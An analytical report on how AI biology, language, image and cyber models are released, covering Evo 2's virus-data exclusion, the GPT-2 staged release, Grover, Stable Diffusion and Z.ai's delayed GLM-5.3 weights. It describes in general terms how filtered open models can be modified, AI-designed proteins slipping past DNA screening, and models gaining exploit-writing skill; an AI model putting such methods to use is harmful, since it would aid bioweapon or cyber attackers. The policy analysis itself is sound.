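Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in Palo Alto, developed Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. The model can predict the effects of mutations and write new stretches of DNA. It learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Evo 2 Trained on 128,000 Genomes Can Now Design Bacterial-Scale DNA*. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* announced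 the release of the model's weights, its training data, and the code for training and running it.

The developers kept viruses that infect only bacteria but left out those that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. NVIDIA lists the same exclusion for the first Evo model.

Leaving out data can work because a model learns from its training examples, so one that has seen no human viruses should be bad at predicting or designing them. The gap in its knowledge remains when someone downloads the model, whereas a filter on a server no longer applies. Leaving out data is therefore one of the few safeguards that a developer can combine with open release. Later tests, including those in Wei, Siegel and Henderson's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, have found that the protection is limited, because people can modify an open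 model and recover some of what the developers left out.

The missing data is therefore not a sufficient reason to release a model that its developer would otherwise consider too dangerous. Excluding the data still has some value, since it avoids giving the ability to everyone who downloads the model. But it also gives a worse tool to scientists who study those viruses to make vaccines.

Managed access, in which developers control who can use a model and how, is one way to reduce that drawback. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from an association of engineering biologists, discusses this option and argues that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk, because the same tools matter for vaccines, farming and medicine. Managed access is harder for a university group than leaving out data, because someone has to check applicants and run the servers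 for years, and a research grant usually ends sooner.

### What protein designers promised

In March 2024 a group of protein designers, including Baker, published voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in their field, and well over 100 scientists signed them. *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article in *Science*, summarises the main ones. Signatories promised to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, run them on models before release, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders.

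Although two of the article's authors had signed the statement as supporters, the article called voluntary commitments necessary but insufficient. It pointed out that society doesn't rely on scientists' promises alone to protect people in medical experiments or to keep live Ebola virus secure. It also cited academic pressure to publish quickly as one reason for formal oversight. That pressure leaves university groups less time to test a model before releasing it.

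There is little sign that testing became common. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, published a first count in Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. It found that fewer than 3% of more than 360 biological models had any safeguards, although the most capable models tended to have more.

In February 2026, Epoch AI published a larger count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Some are specialised biological models, and others are general-purpose language models that can answer questions about biology.

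| Practice | All models | Leading language models | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | 95% | 1.4% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% | Standard practice | Rare |

By these percentages, about 38 models had safeguards, only about 17 of them specialised biological models. Universities produced most of the models in the database. About 58% of all the models came with the code to run them and 23% with open weights, while fewer than 4% were available only through an interface the developer controlled.

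Many of the 97% of models with no reported safeguards do something harmless, such as predicting whether a small molecule will dissolve, and don't need any. Epoch relied on published papers, so a developer that consulted a biosecurity expert but didn't mention it would count as having done nothing. Epoch used AI to extract most of the information, though people checked every safeguard the AI reported. The database also doesn't separate developers who signed the 2024 commitments from those who didn't, so it can't show whether signatories kept them.

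The difference between language models and the other models is still too large for gaps in the records to explain. A company that makes a leading language model has a safety team, paying customers and governments asking questions, while a university group with a new protein model usually has none of these. The US dual-use policy of July 2026 also does not regulate most purely computational work. Academic AI seems to have adopted academic biology's habit of publishing more readily than its habit of review.

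Epoch removed the details of safeguards from its own public database and shares them on request with researchers who have a legitimate interest.

### Sensitive data for vetted applicants

Microsoft researchers used the same approach on a larger scale in a paper that *Science* published in October 2025. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues studied the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. They found that AI design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some of the software failed to recognise. The team did all of this work on computers, without making any of the proteins.

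Before publishing, the researchers warned the people who make and use the screening software and helped them improve it. The improved versions caught most, but not all, of the altered sequences. The paper describes the problem and the fix in general terms. The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which checks who applicants are and what they want the material for before giving them access.

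The reviewers of the bird flu papers wanted something similar in 2011, but there was no organisation to decide who should see the missing details. Microsoft's researchers arranged for one to do this before *Science* published their paper. They could also link the delay to a repair, which is better evidence of a safety motive than a fixed embargo. Microsoft sells neither DNA nor screening software, so it had little to gain from keeping the data secret.

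The method suits some results better than others. A reader can understand a flaw in screening software without seeing the sequences that expose it, so the authors could publish the finding and restrict the data. When a protein model is released, other scientists mainly want the weights. Restricting those to vetted applicants would depart much further from the academic norm, and the developers would have to trust every recipient not to pass on a copy.

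### What best predicts openness?

University origin and business model both correctly predict whether anyone could use the weights in all five releases. The groups at Washington and MIT, and the nonprofit with university partners, let anyone use their weights, and they relied on grants and donations at the time. The two companies without a university parent did not make theirs available to everyone, and both had investors or owners who expected a return.

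The type of model predicts much less about how openly it is released. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 do nearly the same job, but their developers released them on opposite terms. Likewise, Arc released all of its genome model, Evo 2, while Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* puts the code of DeepMind's genome model under an open licence and the weights under separate conditions. The type of model seems to affect safeguards more than openness, since the developers who removed virus data had built broad models that could generate new sequences. Evo 2 was among the most open of the five, even though its ability to write DNA makes it one of the more worrying types.

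Following the same researchers as their funding changes is the best way to separate the effect of a lab's origin from that of its business model. The ESM3 team released its previous model, ESM-2, while working at Meta, under a licence that allowed commercial use. Meta was not a university, but it also had no drug business to protect. The researchers then started a company to earn money from protein design, and they restricted ESM3.

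Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a nonprofit research organisation, acquired EvolutionaryScale in 2025, according to BioAtlas' *ESM3 entered the model lineage*. By May 2026, EvolutionaryScale's *esm3-sm-open-v1*, the page for its small open model, listed a licence that permits commercial use. Biohub may have allowed commercial use because it had no need to sell the model. The model was also nearly two years old by then and worth less, which may explain part of the change.

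DeepMind, by contrast, became less open under Demis Hassabis. He led the company when it released AlphaFold 2 in full and when it published AlphaFold 3 without code. He also led Isomorphic, which kept IsoDDE secret. The predictions became more commercially valuable at each step, while his academic training stayed the same and so cannot explain the change.

Business model is therefore the best predictor of whether a model is opened in this small group, and what a company sells seems to matter more than whether it seeks a profit. A company that sells drugs loses an advantage when it gives away the model it uses to find them, while one that sells software and support can gain users from an open model, as Boltz's founders say they have. University origin may still matter independently, because the MIT team chose to open a model it could have licensed. Academic scientists also changed what DeepMind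 did with AlphaFold 3, although they had no authority over the company.

None of the developers of these five releases is known to have withheld a whole model because it was dangerous. Where safety affected a release, developers removed some data or blocked a few requests, so these cases can't show what a university-born company would do if a valuable model were also clearly dangerous. Boltz comes closest to a company facing that choice because it came from a university and sells access to its models, but it is too new a business to show whether its openness will last.

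## How did staged release enter AI, and how did academics respond?

Staged release became a public issue in AI in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit outside any university, and a month after announcing GPT-2 it announced a structure that would allow investors a limited profit. Many academics objected to OpenAI's caution, and some students set out to show that it was pointless. GPT-2 wrote plausible but rambling text, so the danger they were arguing about was fairly small.

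### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or fill social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions of the model wrote better text, so the lab released the smaller ones first and studied them before deciding about the larger ones.

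| Date (2019) | Weights released | Published with them |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI published weights at every step and could not withdraw them afterward, so its method could only delay the larger versions. Developers who stage a release today more often start with hosted access and publish the weights later, if at all. Even the last step fell short of full academic openness, because OpenAI never released the complete training data or the training code.

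### What OpenAI studied between the steps

OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2, probably because of the publicity in February, but no sign that these people had the skills or plans to do it. The talk had declined by mid-May.

Four outside research groups, three of them at universities, also studied the model. The standard partnership agreement required them to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, but only on safety grounds. Biotechnology companies and DeepMind have screened papers for commercial reasons as well, which the written terms of this agreement did not allow.

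Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had continued from a real *New York Times* opening. Readers found the best samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. Samples from the two largest versions scored around 75%, about the same as the real article. In a follow-up without hand-picked samples, the gap in credibility between the two largest versions was smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million versions. By this measure, OpenAI gave up most of the protection of staged release when it released the 774-million version in August.

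A group at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it soon produced text consistent with each ideology. The extra training also made the text harder for an existing detector to recognise.

OpenAI's detector identified text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, in a test where half the samples were machine-written. Its flags would be much less reliable where such text is rare. If 100 of 10,000 articles were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

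Solaiman and colleagues gave three reasons for releasing the full model in November: they had seen many useful applications, they had found little evidence of misuse, and they accepted that a determined group could build its own copy. Their evidence about misuse was weak, because monitoring public forums reveals little about governments or organised criminals, as they acknowledged, and could only detect misuse of the versions already available. Still, they had looked for nine months and found no strong reason to keep waiting.

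### Grover, a generator released to catch fake news

In May 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) described Grover, a model built to write fake news. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit in Seattle, designed it to write an article to match a given headline, date and publication. Paid raters gave human-written propaganda an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten it.

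Zellers and colleagues argued for releasing Grover because it was also the best detector of its own writing. When trained on 5,000 Grover articles, the best of the other systems distinguished them from human-written news with 73% accuracy, while Grover reached 92%. Programs that generate text usually avoid the least likely words, which people use occasionally. The researchers thought a detector built from the same model would be best at detecting the absence of those words.

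Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student and the paper's first author, gave three reasons for release in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought current models were too poor and too hard to control to do much damage. They were also cheap to copy. Grover had cost about $35,000, including $10,000 to collect the training articles, so a serious propagandist could afford a larger model. Finally, researchers needed the weights to study attacks and build defences.

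OpenAI's results weakened the last reason. Its best detector used RoBERTa, a Facebook model not designed to write articles, and it outperformed a detector of similar size built from GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues noted that this partly contradicted the Grover findings. If OpenAI was right, defenders mainly needed samples of a model's writing, which a lab can publish without the weights, as OpenAI had done in May.

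The Grover team released its model more cautiously than its arguments suggest. It published the code and the smaller versions, and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that the team made that version public some months later. Zellers wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired the decision to share the largest version with researchers, but he disliked vetting applicants because it took time and his team had invented the rules alone. He suggested that peer reviewers might vote on whether to release the weights of risky models.

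### Two student copies of GPT-2

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model the same size as the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He made his case on 6 June 2019, discussed it with other researchers, including some at OpenAI, and announced a week later that he would keep the model private.

His copy was poor. On a standard word-prediction test, where lower scores are better, it scored 109 and OpenAI's model scored 8.6. In *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model*, he wrote that it was probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, although he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He still withheld it because someone might improve it cheaply and publishing it would undermine his new argument for caution.

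That August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a working copy of GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues argued that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to replicate. Gokaslan and Cohen described themselves as "two masters students, with no prior experience in language modeling" who had replicated it. They also accepted the Grover team's view that generators were the best defence against generated text.

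The students' success showed that OpenAI could not hold the technology back for long, but it made copying look easier than it was. They adapted Grover's published code and used computing time donated by Google, which would have cost about $50,000 to rent. Leahy had similar hardware but got a much worse result. Each open release made the next copy easier, so the replication was partly a result of academic openness and not a fully independent reason for it.

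The students' training data stayed in use longer than the model. OpenAI had not published its collection of web pages, so the students built a substitute called OpenWebText. In early 2023 it was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face, peaking at roughly 1.2 million downloads in a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Facebook had also used it to train RoBERTa, the model on which OpenAI built its own detector. Data published in defiance of OpenAI's caution therefore had an unplanned defensive benefit.

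Neither side communicated well. The Brown students tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers about technical details, without success. OpenAI complained that it could rarely find out how far other groups had got in copying the model. It recommended better communication channels between labs, because one lab's decision to wait achieves little if another is about to publish.

### Where the two sides disagreed

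Academics disagreed about OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI research, published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* within days of the announcement, and in March it ran an essay arguing the opposite. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to generate hype.

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to break the quarrel into questions that people could investigate. They noted that a well-known set of ethical principles, the Montréal Declaration, asks for AI research to stay open to all and also for limits on publication when dangerous misuse is likely. They thought people weighed these aims differently because of three kinds of belief:

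- **Risks.** Publication can help people cause harm, but secrecy can concentrate power in a few rich companies and countries.
- **Effectiveness.** Holding back a result may achieve nothing if others will soon publish it, or it may give defenders time to prepare.
- **Future needs.** Practising caution on weak models is worthwhile if dangerous ones are coming soon, and mostly a waste of effort if they are not.

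The last belief best explains how OpenAI could be wrong about the danger of GPT-2 and still have a reasonable case for staged release. Practicing a cautious release is useful even if the model turns out to be harmless. But each false alarm also makes people less willing to respond to the next one, a drawback that Whittlestone and Ovadya did not discuss.

They also pointed out that academics were never completely open and often left out the code, data or models that others needed to repeat their work, usually for practical or commercial reasons. A lab can vary what it releases, when and to whom, so "open or closed" is too crude a choice. They wanted institutions to govern these decisions, partly so that labs could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

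### Does publishing help defenders more than attackers?

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing a particular piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce its misuse. They left out other benefits, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their answer was only one consideration in deciding whether to publish.

Publication helps attackers most when they could not have made the discovery themselves but have the skill to use it. Who benefits therefore depends on what is released. A new idea helps skilled teams, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help those who cannot pay for training.

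For defenders, it matters whether they already knew about the problem, whether a solution exists and how hard it is to put in place. A company can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to millions of computers, so responsible disclosure, in which publication waits for a repair, works well for software.

Both sides of the GPT-2 debate borrowed from software security's disclosure practices. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe, Gokaslan criticised the delay by pointing out that software companies often get only about a month to fix a flaw.

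Shevlane and Dafoe thought the comparison with computer security was misleading because misuse of AI often exploits how people live. They cited criminals who had faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and nobody can send out an update that changes this. A detector might help, but using it could mean monitoring private calls, and an attacker who has the detector can discard any fakes it catches. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

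They also answered the students' argument that someone else would publish anyway. If every researcher reasons like this, everything gets published, even when all of them would prefer restraint. They advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is sensible when researchers can influence each other, but less convincing when a competitor is certain to publish regardless.

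Some people argued for release from opposite premises. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he argued that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access. Both arguments can be made in good faith, but someone who favours release whether or not a model is dangerous probably has another reason for it.

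Their comparison needs some adjustment for models that attack software, because software can be repaired. However, repairing one program does not stop a model from finding flaws in the next.

### What researchers wanted in 2019

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2. They emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of a sample of non-respondents, so the results lean towards academic opinion.

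On one survey question, 59% of those asked agreed that research institutions, including companies, should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm, though only 20% agreed strongly. Another 33% disagreed. The survey defined this review as a discussion of at least an hour that included the lead and senior authors and could lead them to withhold parts of the research. This is much weaker than the review biologists face when they apply for federal money, since the authors could hold the discussion by themselves.

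Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). Each person rated three of seven parts.

| Part of the research | All respondents | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of methods | 4.81 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Results | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.65 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 | 4.47 | 4.53 |
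| Algorithms | 4.30 | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| Code | 3.74 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Training data | 3.54 | 3.60 | 3.28 |
| Trained model | 3.46 | 3.54 | 3.05 |

Of the respondents, 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. In 2019, academics therefore had a strong norm of publishing papers and a much weaker norm of releasing weights, which are the riskiest thing to publish. A professor who published papers but kept a model private would not have broken any rule that most colleagues recognised.

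Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between academic and industry researchers. The largest gap, on trained models, is about twice its standard error, but one such gap among seven comparisons can easily arise by chance. The groups were small (107 and 42 people, with a few in both), so the survey can't rule out a moderate difference, but it gives little support to the idea that academics and company scientists held very different values. It measured only opinions, and a company scientist may favour sharing a model that the employer will not release.

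Where people had studied seems to have mattered more. Those with a first degree from Asia averaged 4.04 on sharing trained models, compared with 3.16 for those with one from North America. These groups were also small, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about crediting a Chinese company's openness to its university origins.

In 2020 the machine learning conference NeurIPS required authors to discuss the wider impact of their work and rejected four papers on ethical grounds. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, began a project on publication norms with OpenAI in 2019. In 2021 it recommended that researchers discuss possible harms in their papers, that research leaders consider them early in a project, and that conferences set up a separate review for risky work. These recommendations were voluntary, and a conference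 that rejects a paper cannot stop its authors from posting the model weights themselves.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a paper by Stanford academics, went further by recommending audits during a staged release, with a neutral board to decide who gets early access. Developers that choose their own testers can favour friendly ones, and the board would help protect auditors from losing their access if they published unflattering results.

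### Alpaca: a withdrawn demo and public code

In March 2023 another group at Stanford released Alpaca, a model that followed instructions roughly as ChatGPT did. The group started with the smallest version of LLaMA, which Meta had offered to approved researchers and someone had leaked online. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 example instructions and answers, and trained LLaMA on these. The process cost less than $600.

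The team put a demonstration online with a filter for harmful content and published the data and training code. It took the demonstration down about a week later, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters, but left the data and code public.

Taking down the demonstration protected the public less than it might seem. It was the only part of the release that the team could monitor or switch off, and anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights could use the code to rebuild Alpaca without a filter. The decision made some sense, since a website helps people who could not train a model themselves, and the risk was modest in any case. But it shows how a limited budget can lead a university group to favour irreversible release, since leaving code online costs almost nothing.

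### From latent diffusion to Black Forest Labs

The image generator Stable Diffusion also started at a university. In late 2021 Björn Ommer's group at LMU Munich and a co-author at the start-up Runway described latent diffusion, a method that creates an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it, which takes much less computing power than working on the full image. The group published its code and weights, as computer science groups normally do.

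Stability AI, a London company, then provided computing power for a larger model, which became Stable Diffusion. It planned to offer hosted access before releasing the weights in August 2022, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability officially published them that month under a licence that prohibited various harmful uses. Staged release failed again in October, when Runway, which also had the weights, released an updated version that Stability was still holding back.

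Stable Diffusion came with a filter that users could easily disable. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, documented criminals using open image models to produce sexual images of children. So people did serious harm with a model from this period, although the GPT-2 debate had been mostly about text and disinformation.

Robin Rombach and several of his co-authors on the latent diffusion paper joined Stability, then left in 2024 and founded Black Forest Labs. The company is university-born in the sense that its founders developed their best-known work in a university group, though they worked at Stability before starting it. Its first set of models, FLUX.1, had three levels of openness. The best version was available only through hosted access, a second had public weights for non-commercial use, and a faster, less capable version was free for any use.

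The company kept this arrangement for FLUX.2 in November 2025, hosting the strongest versions and offering a large version for download under a non-commercial licence. It has also tested open models for misuse before release and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known abuse images from some of its training data. The founders now do more review and give away less than they did at the university.

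Commercial motives explain fairly well what the company releases and what it withholds. It withholds the models that customers are most likely to pay for, and concern about misuse alone would not explain why businesses must buy a licence for weights that hobbyists can download free. But it still publishes more than a company that offers only hosted access. Its founders' academic habits and the publicity that made Stable Diffusion famous may be part of the reason.

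### Arguments that depended on weak models

Academics in these cases usually published, but they were concerned about harm. The Grover team vetted applicants, Leahy kept his model private, and most of the researchers in the survey wanted some review. But no one outside the projects had the authority to stop a release. Leahy changed his mind because other researchers persuaded him. Nobody persuaded the Brown students not to publish, so they did.

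The academics' case for release also depended on what models were like in 2019. Zellers argued that they were too weak to do much damage and cheap enough for any serious attacker to copy. Neither claim necessarily holds for a model that can find and exploit software flaws and that few organisations could afford to train, so someone could accept his reasoning about 2019 and still oppose releasing such a model.

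Old models have meanwhile become even cheaper to train. By May 2024, a programmer could train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20, according to *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024). That year Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, compared the release decision to a financial bet in which an investor is right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison, 2024).

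## What did Z.ai do when its model learned to exploit software?

Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private for two weeks in August 2026 and then published them. It announced the delay and its length on the day it launched the model. GLM-5.3 was good at finding flaws in software and much better than its predecessor at writing exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. This capability was more serious than the one that led OpenAI to delay GPT-2, mainly over fears of fake news and abuse. Z.ai's investors had also just rewarded it for openness.

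### From a Tsinghua laboratory to the stock market

Z.ai began in Tang Jie's laboratory at Tsinghua, where he is still a professor, and the company still writes up its models much as a research group would. In *GLM-5.3*, the model card that describes the model to people who may download it, Z.ai asks them to cite a technical report with more than 100 authors. Tang is listed last, as the head of a laboratory usually is.

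Openness was also part of Z.ai's business recovery. The business news site KrASIA reported that the company's leaders held an emergency strategy meeting in May 2025, after it fell behind in selling AI to large organisations. Z.ai moved early into models that write software, and its open models won it a reputation abroad. People familiar with its finances later told the Chinese publication 36Kr that it had become China's largest model developer by annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions and similar income. Its shares began trading in Hong Kong in early January 2026.

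### The reward for opening GLM-5.2

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on Saturday, 13 June 2026, and said it would publish the weights within days. On Monday morning its shares rose by as much as 48%, to HK$1,620, according to *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026). By noon they had fallen back to HK$1,404, still up about 28%. Z.ai published the weights on 16 June under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell software with almost no conditions. By late June the shares had risen more than 2,000% since January, according to KrASIA.

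Investors were probably reacting to more than open weights. Z.ai released the model one day after the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's strongest models, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Z.ai was also selling subscriptions for a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium plans. A cheap closed model might have pleased investors that week too. Still, Chang linked Monday's rise to the plan to open the weights, and Z.ai's managers had good reason to think shareholders liked open models.

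Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported some security researchers' concern that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to obtain. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. CAISI (2026) rated the model's cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, and described its safeguards as mixed.

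The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar estimate. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. With a gap of four to seven months, an open model would match the best closed models of April 2026 some time between August and November. Z.ai's leaders may not have expected that open model to be their own next one.

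### Tang Jie's case for openness

In a July 2026 internal memo obtained by Bloomberg, Tang argued that the most capable AI models should stay broadly accessible rather than be left to a select few, according to Popa. He thought that security came from broad participation, sharing and oversight. Because the founder of a listed company must expect memos to leak, the memo is only somewhat better evidence of his views than a press release would be.

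A recent incident supports him. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a security breach that involved OpenAI's models, because the guardrails on leading US models stopped them from helping, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Defenders with their own copy of a model don't need permission from suppliers, who sometimes mistake defence for attack.

But broad participation includes attackers, and a developer can't exclude anyone once the weights are public. Shevlane and Dafoe considered software a relatively good case for disclosure because its owners can repair it, but repairs take time. Tang's argument is therefore strongest if defenders can use the model before attackers do. Five weeks after Bloomberg's report, Z.ai had to decide how much of a head start to give defenders.

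### What GLM-5.3 could do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote in its launch post, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), so it had not trained a new model from scratch. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a very large body of text, when the developer can set it tasks and reward success. The table gives Z.ai's own results from the model card.

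| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known bugs in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn bugs in a browser component into attacks, scored by how far it gets | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | Complete exploits, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

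The results on the two exploit tests matter more than the CyberGym result, which got the most attention. CyberGym's 1,507 tasks involve previously discovered bugs, and a DeepSeek model scored 83.3% on it, so GLM-5.3's lead was narrow even among open models. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on one exploit test and more than three times as high on the other. It was still well behind the best closed models on both, and it completed only 15% of the ExploitGym tasks.

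ExploitBench is also an imperfect measure. It tests attacks on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and gives credit for each step towards full control. According to noze, the benchmark's developers found that models often earned that credit through a different bug from the intended one, in nearly two-thirds of cases for one model. A high score shows that a model can find some way in, which is what worries defenders, but not that it can exploit a particular flaw on demand.

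News reports disagreed about which Claude model scored 83.8% on CyberGym. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* attributed the score to Mythos 5, and Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) also named Mythos 5 as the model that GLM-5.3 had beaten. Axios named Fable 5, and the model card lists "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". "Fallback" presumably means that another model took over when Fable 5 refused a task, though the card doesn't explain the term. The card is the best source because Z.ai compiled the comparison. The difference matters because Fable is the version that Anthropic sells generally, while it restricts access to Mythos.

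Neither version supports a claim that GLM-5.3 was better at finding bugs. Z.ai ran each of the 1,507 tasks once, so a score near 84% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, more than the 0.7-point lead.

### Did Z.ai intend the new skill?

The model card lists the result under "Emergent Cyber Capability" and says the skill "developed faster than we expected". But Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Z.ai wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, but that its ability to exploit them improved more than the company had intended.

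If that is right, the surprise was how much the skill grew. Some growth was predictable, because finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it, and a model rewarded for finding flaws is likely to get better at exploiting them. American rules for dangerous biology research have covered effects that scientists could reasonably expect, as well as those they intended. A similar rule for AI would have called for a review before this training started. By 14 August, Z.ai already had the capability and could decide only who else would get it.

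### 2,436 flaws in 269 projects

Z.ai also announced that its models had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The research firm SemiAnalysis, citing Z.ai's post, reported that the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average and that the oldest dated from 1981. Z.ai listed the findings in a public register without details of the unfixed flaws.

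The severity of the flaws is less clear. SemiAnalysis reports 1,097 findings of medium to high severity, while noze, which examined the register on 18 August, describes the same number as critical and high. SemiAnalysis's milder description follows Z.ai's post and would include many flaws of little use to attackers.

People did much of this work. Z.ai's partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent Xuanwu Lab, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Another company, Clouditera Security, submitted 1,364 of the findings, or 56%. A Tsinghua laboratory submitted 325 and a Nankai laboratory 212, together about 22%. noze argued that these figures describe a disclosure programme rather than a model. It cited the CyberGym researchers' own search for new bugs, in which people could confirm only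 nine previously unknown flaws from 759 crashes.

Z.ai chose the outside testers, who included a laboratory at its founder's university. Nothing suggests that they were lenient, but they mainly used GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in other people's software. Their work shows how useful the model is to defenders but provides little evidence about whether its weights were safe to publish.

### Two weeks of restricted access

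Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to KrASIA, paying customers could use the model on the company's servers from the first day, while "trusted access" limited the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to selected partners and verified users. TechNode (2026) reported that the weights would follow in two weeks, after additional safety evaluation. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reported that Z.ai also opened OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws. The people who maintain open-source software, often as volunteers, were among those who could use such scans.

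Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Only the training is part of the weights, so people who download the model would not get the other two protections. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after release, Axios reported.

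Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He took this as a sign that risk management for open models in China was becoming "more sophisticated". In September Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter listed the case as a staged model release. Wagner's claim covers only public justifications, and other Chinese labs may have delayed models for safety without announcing it. A public explanation is still useful because people can compare it with what the company does next.

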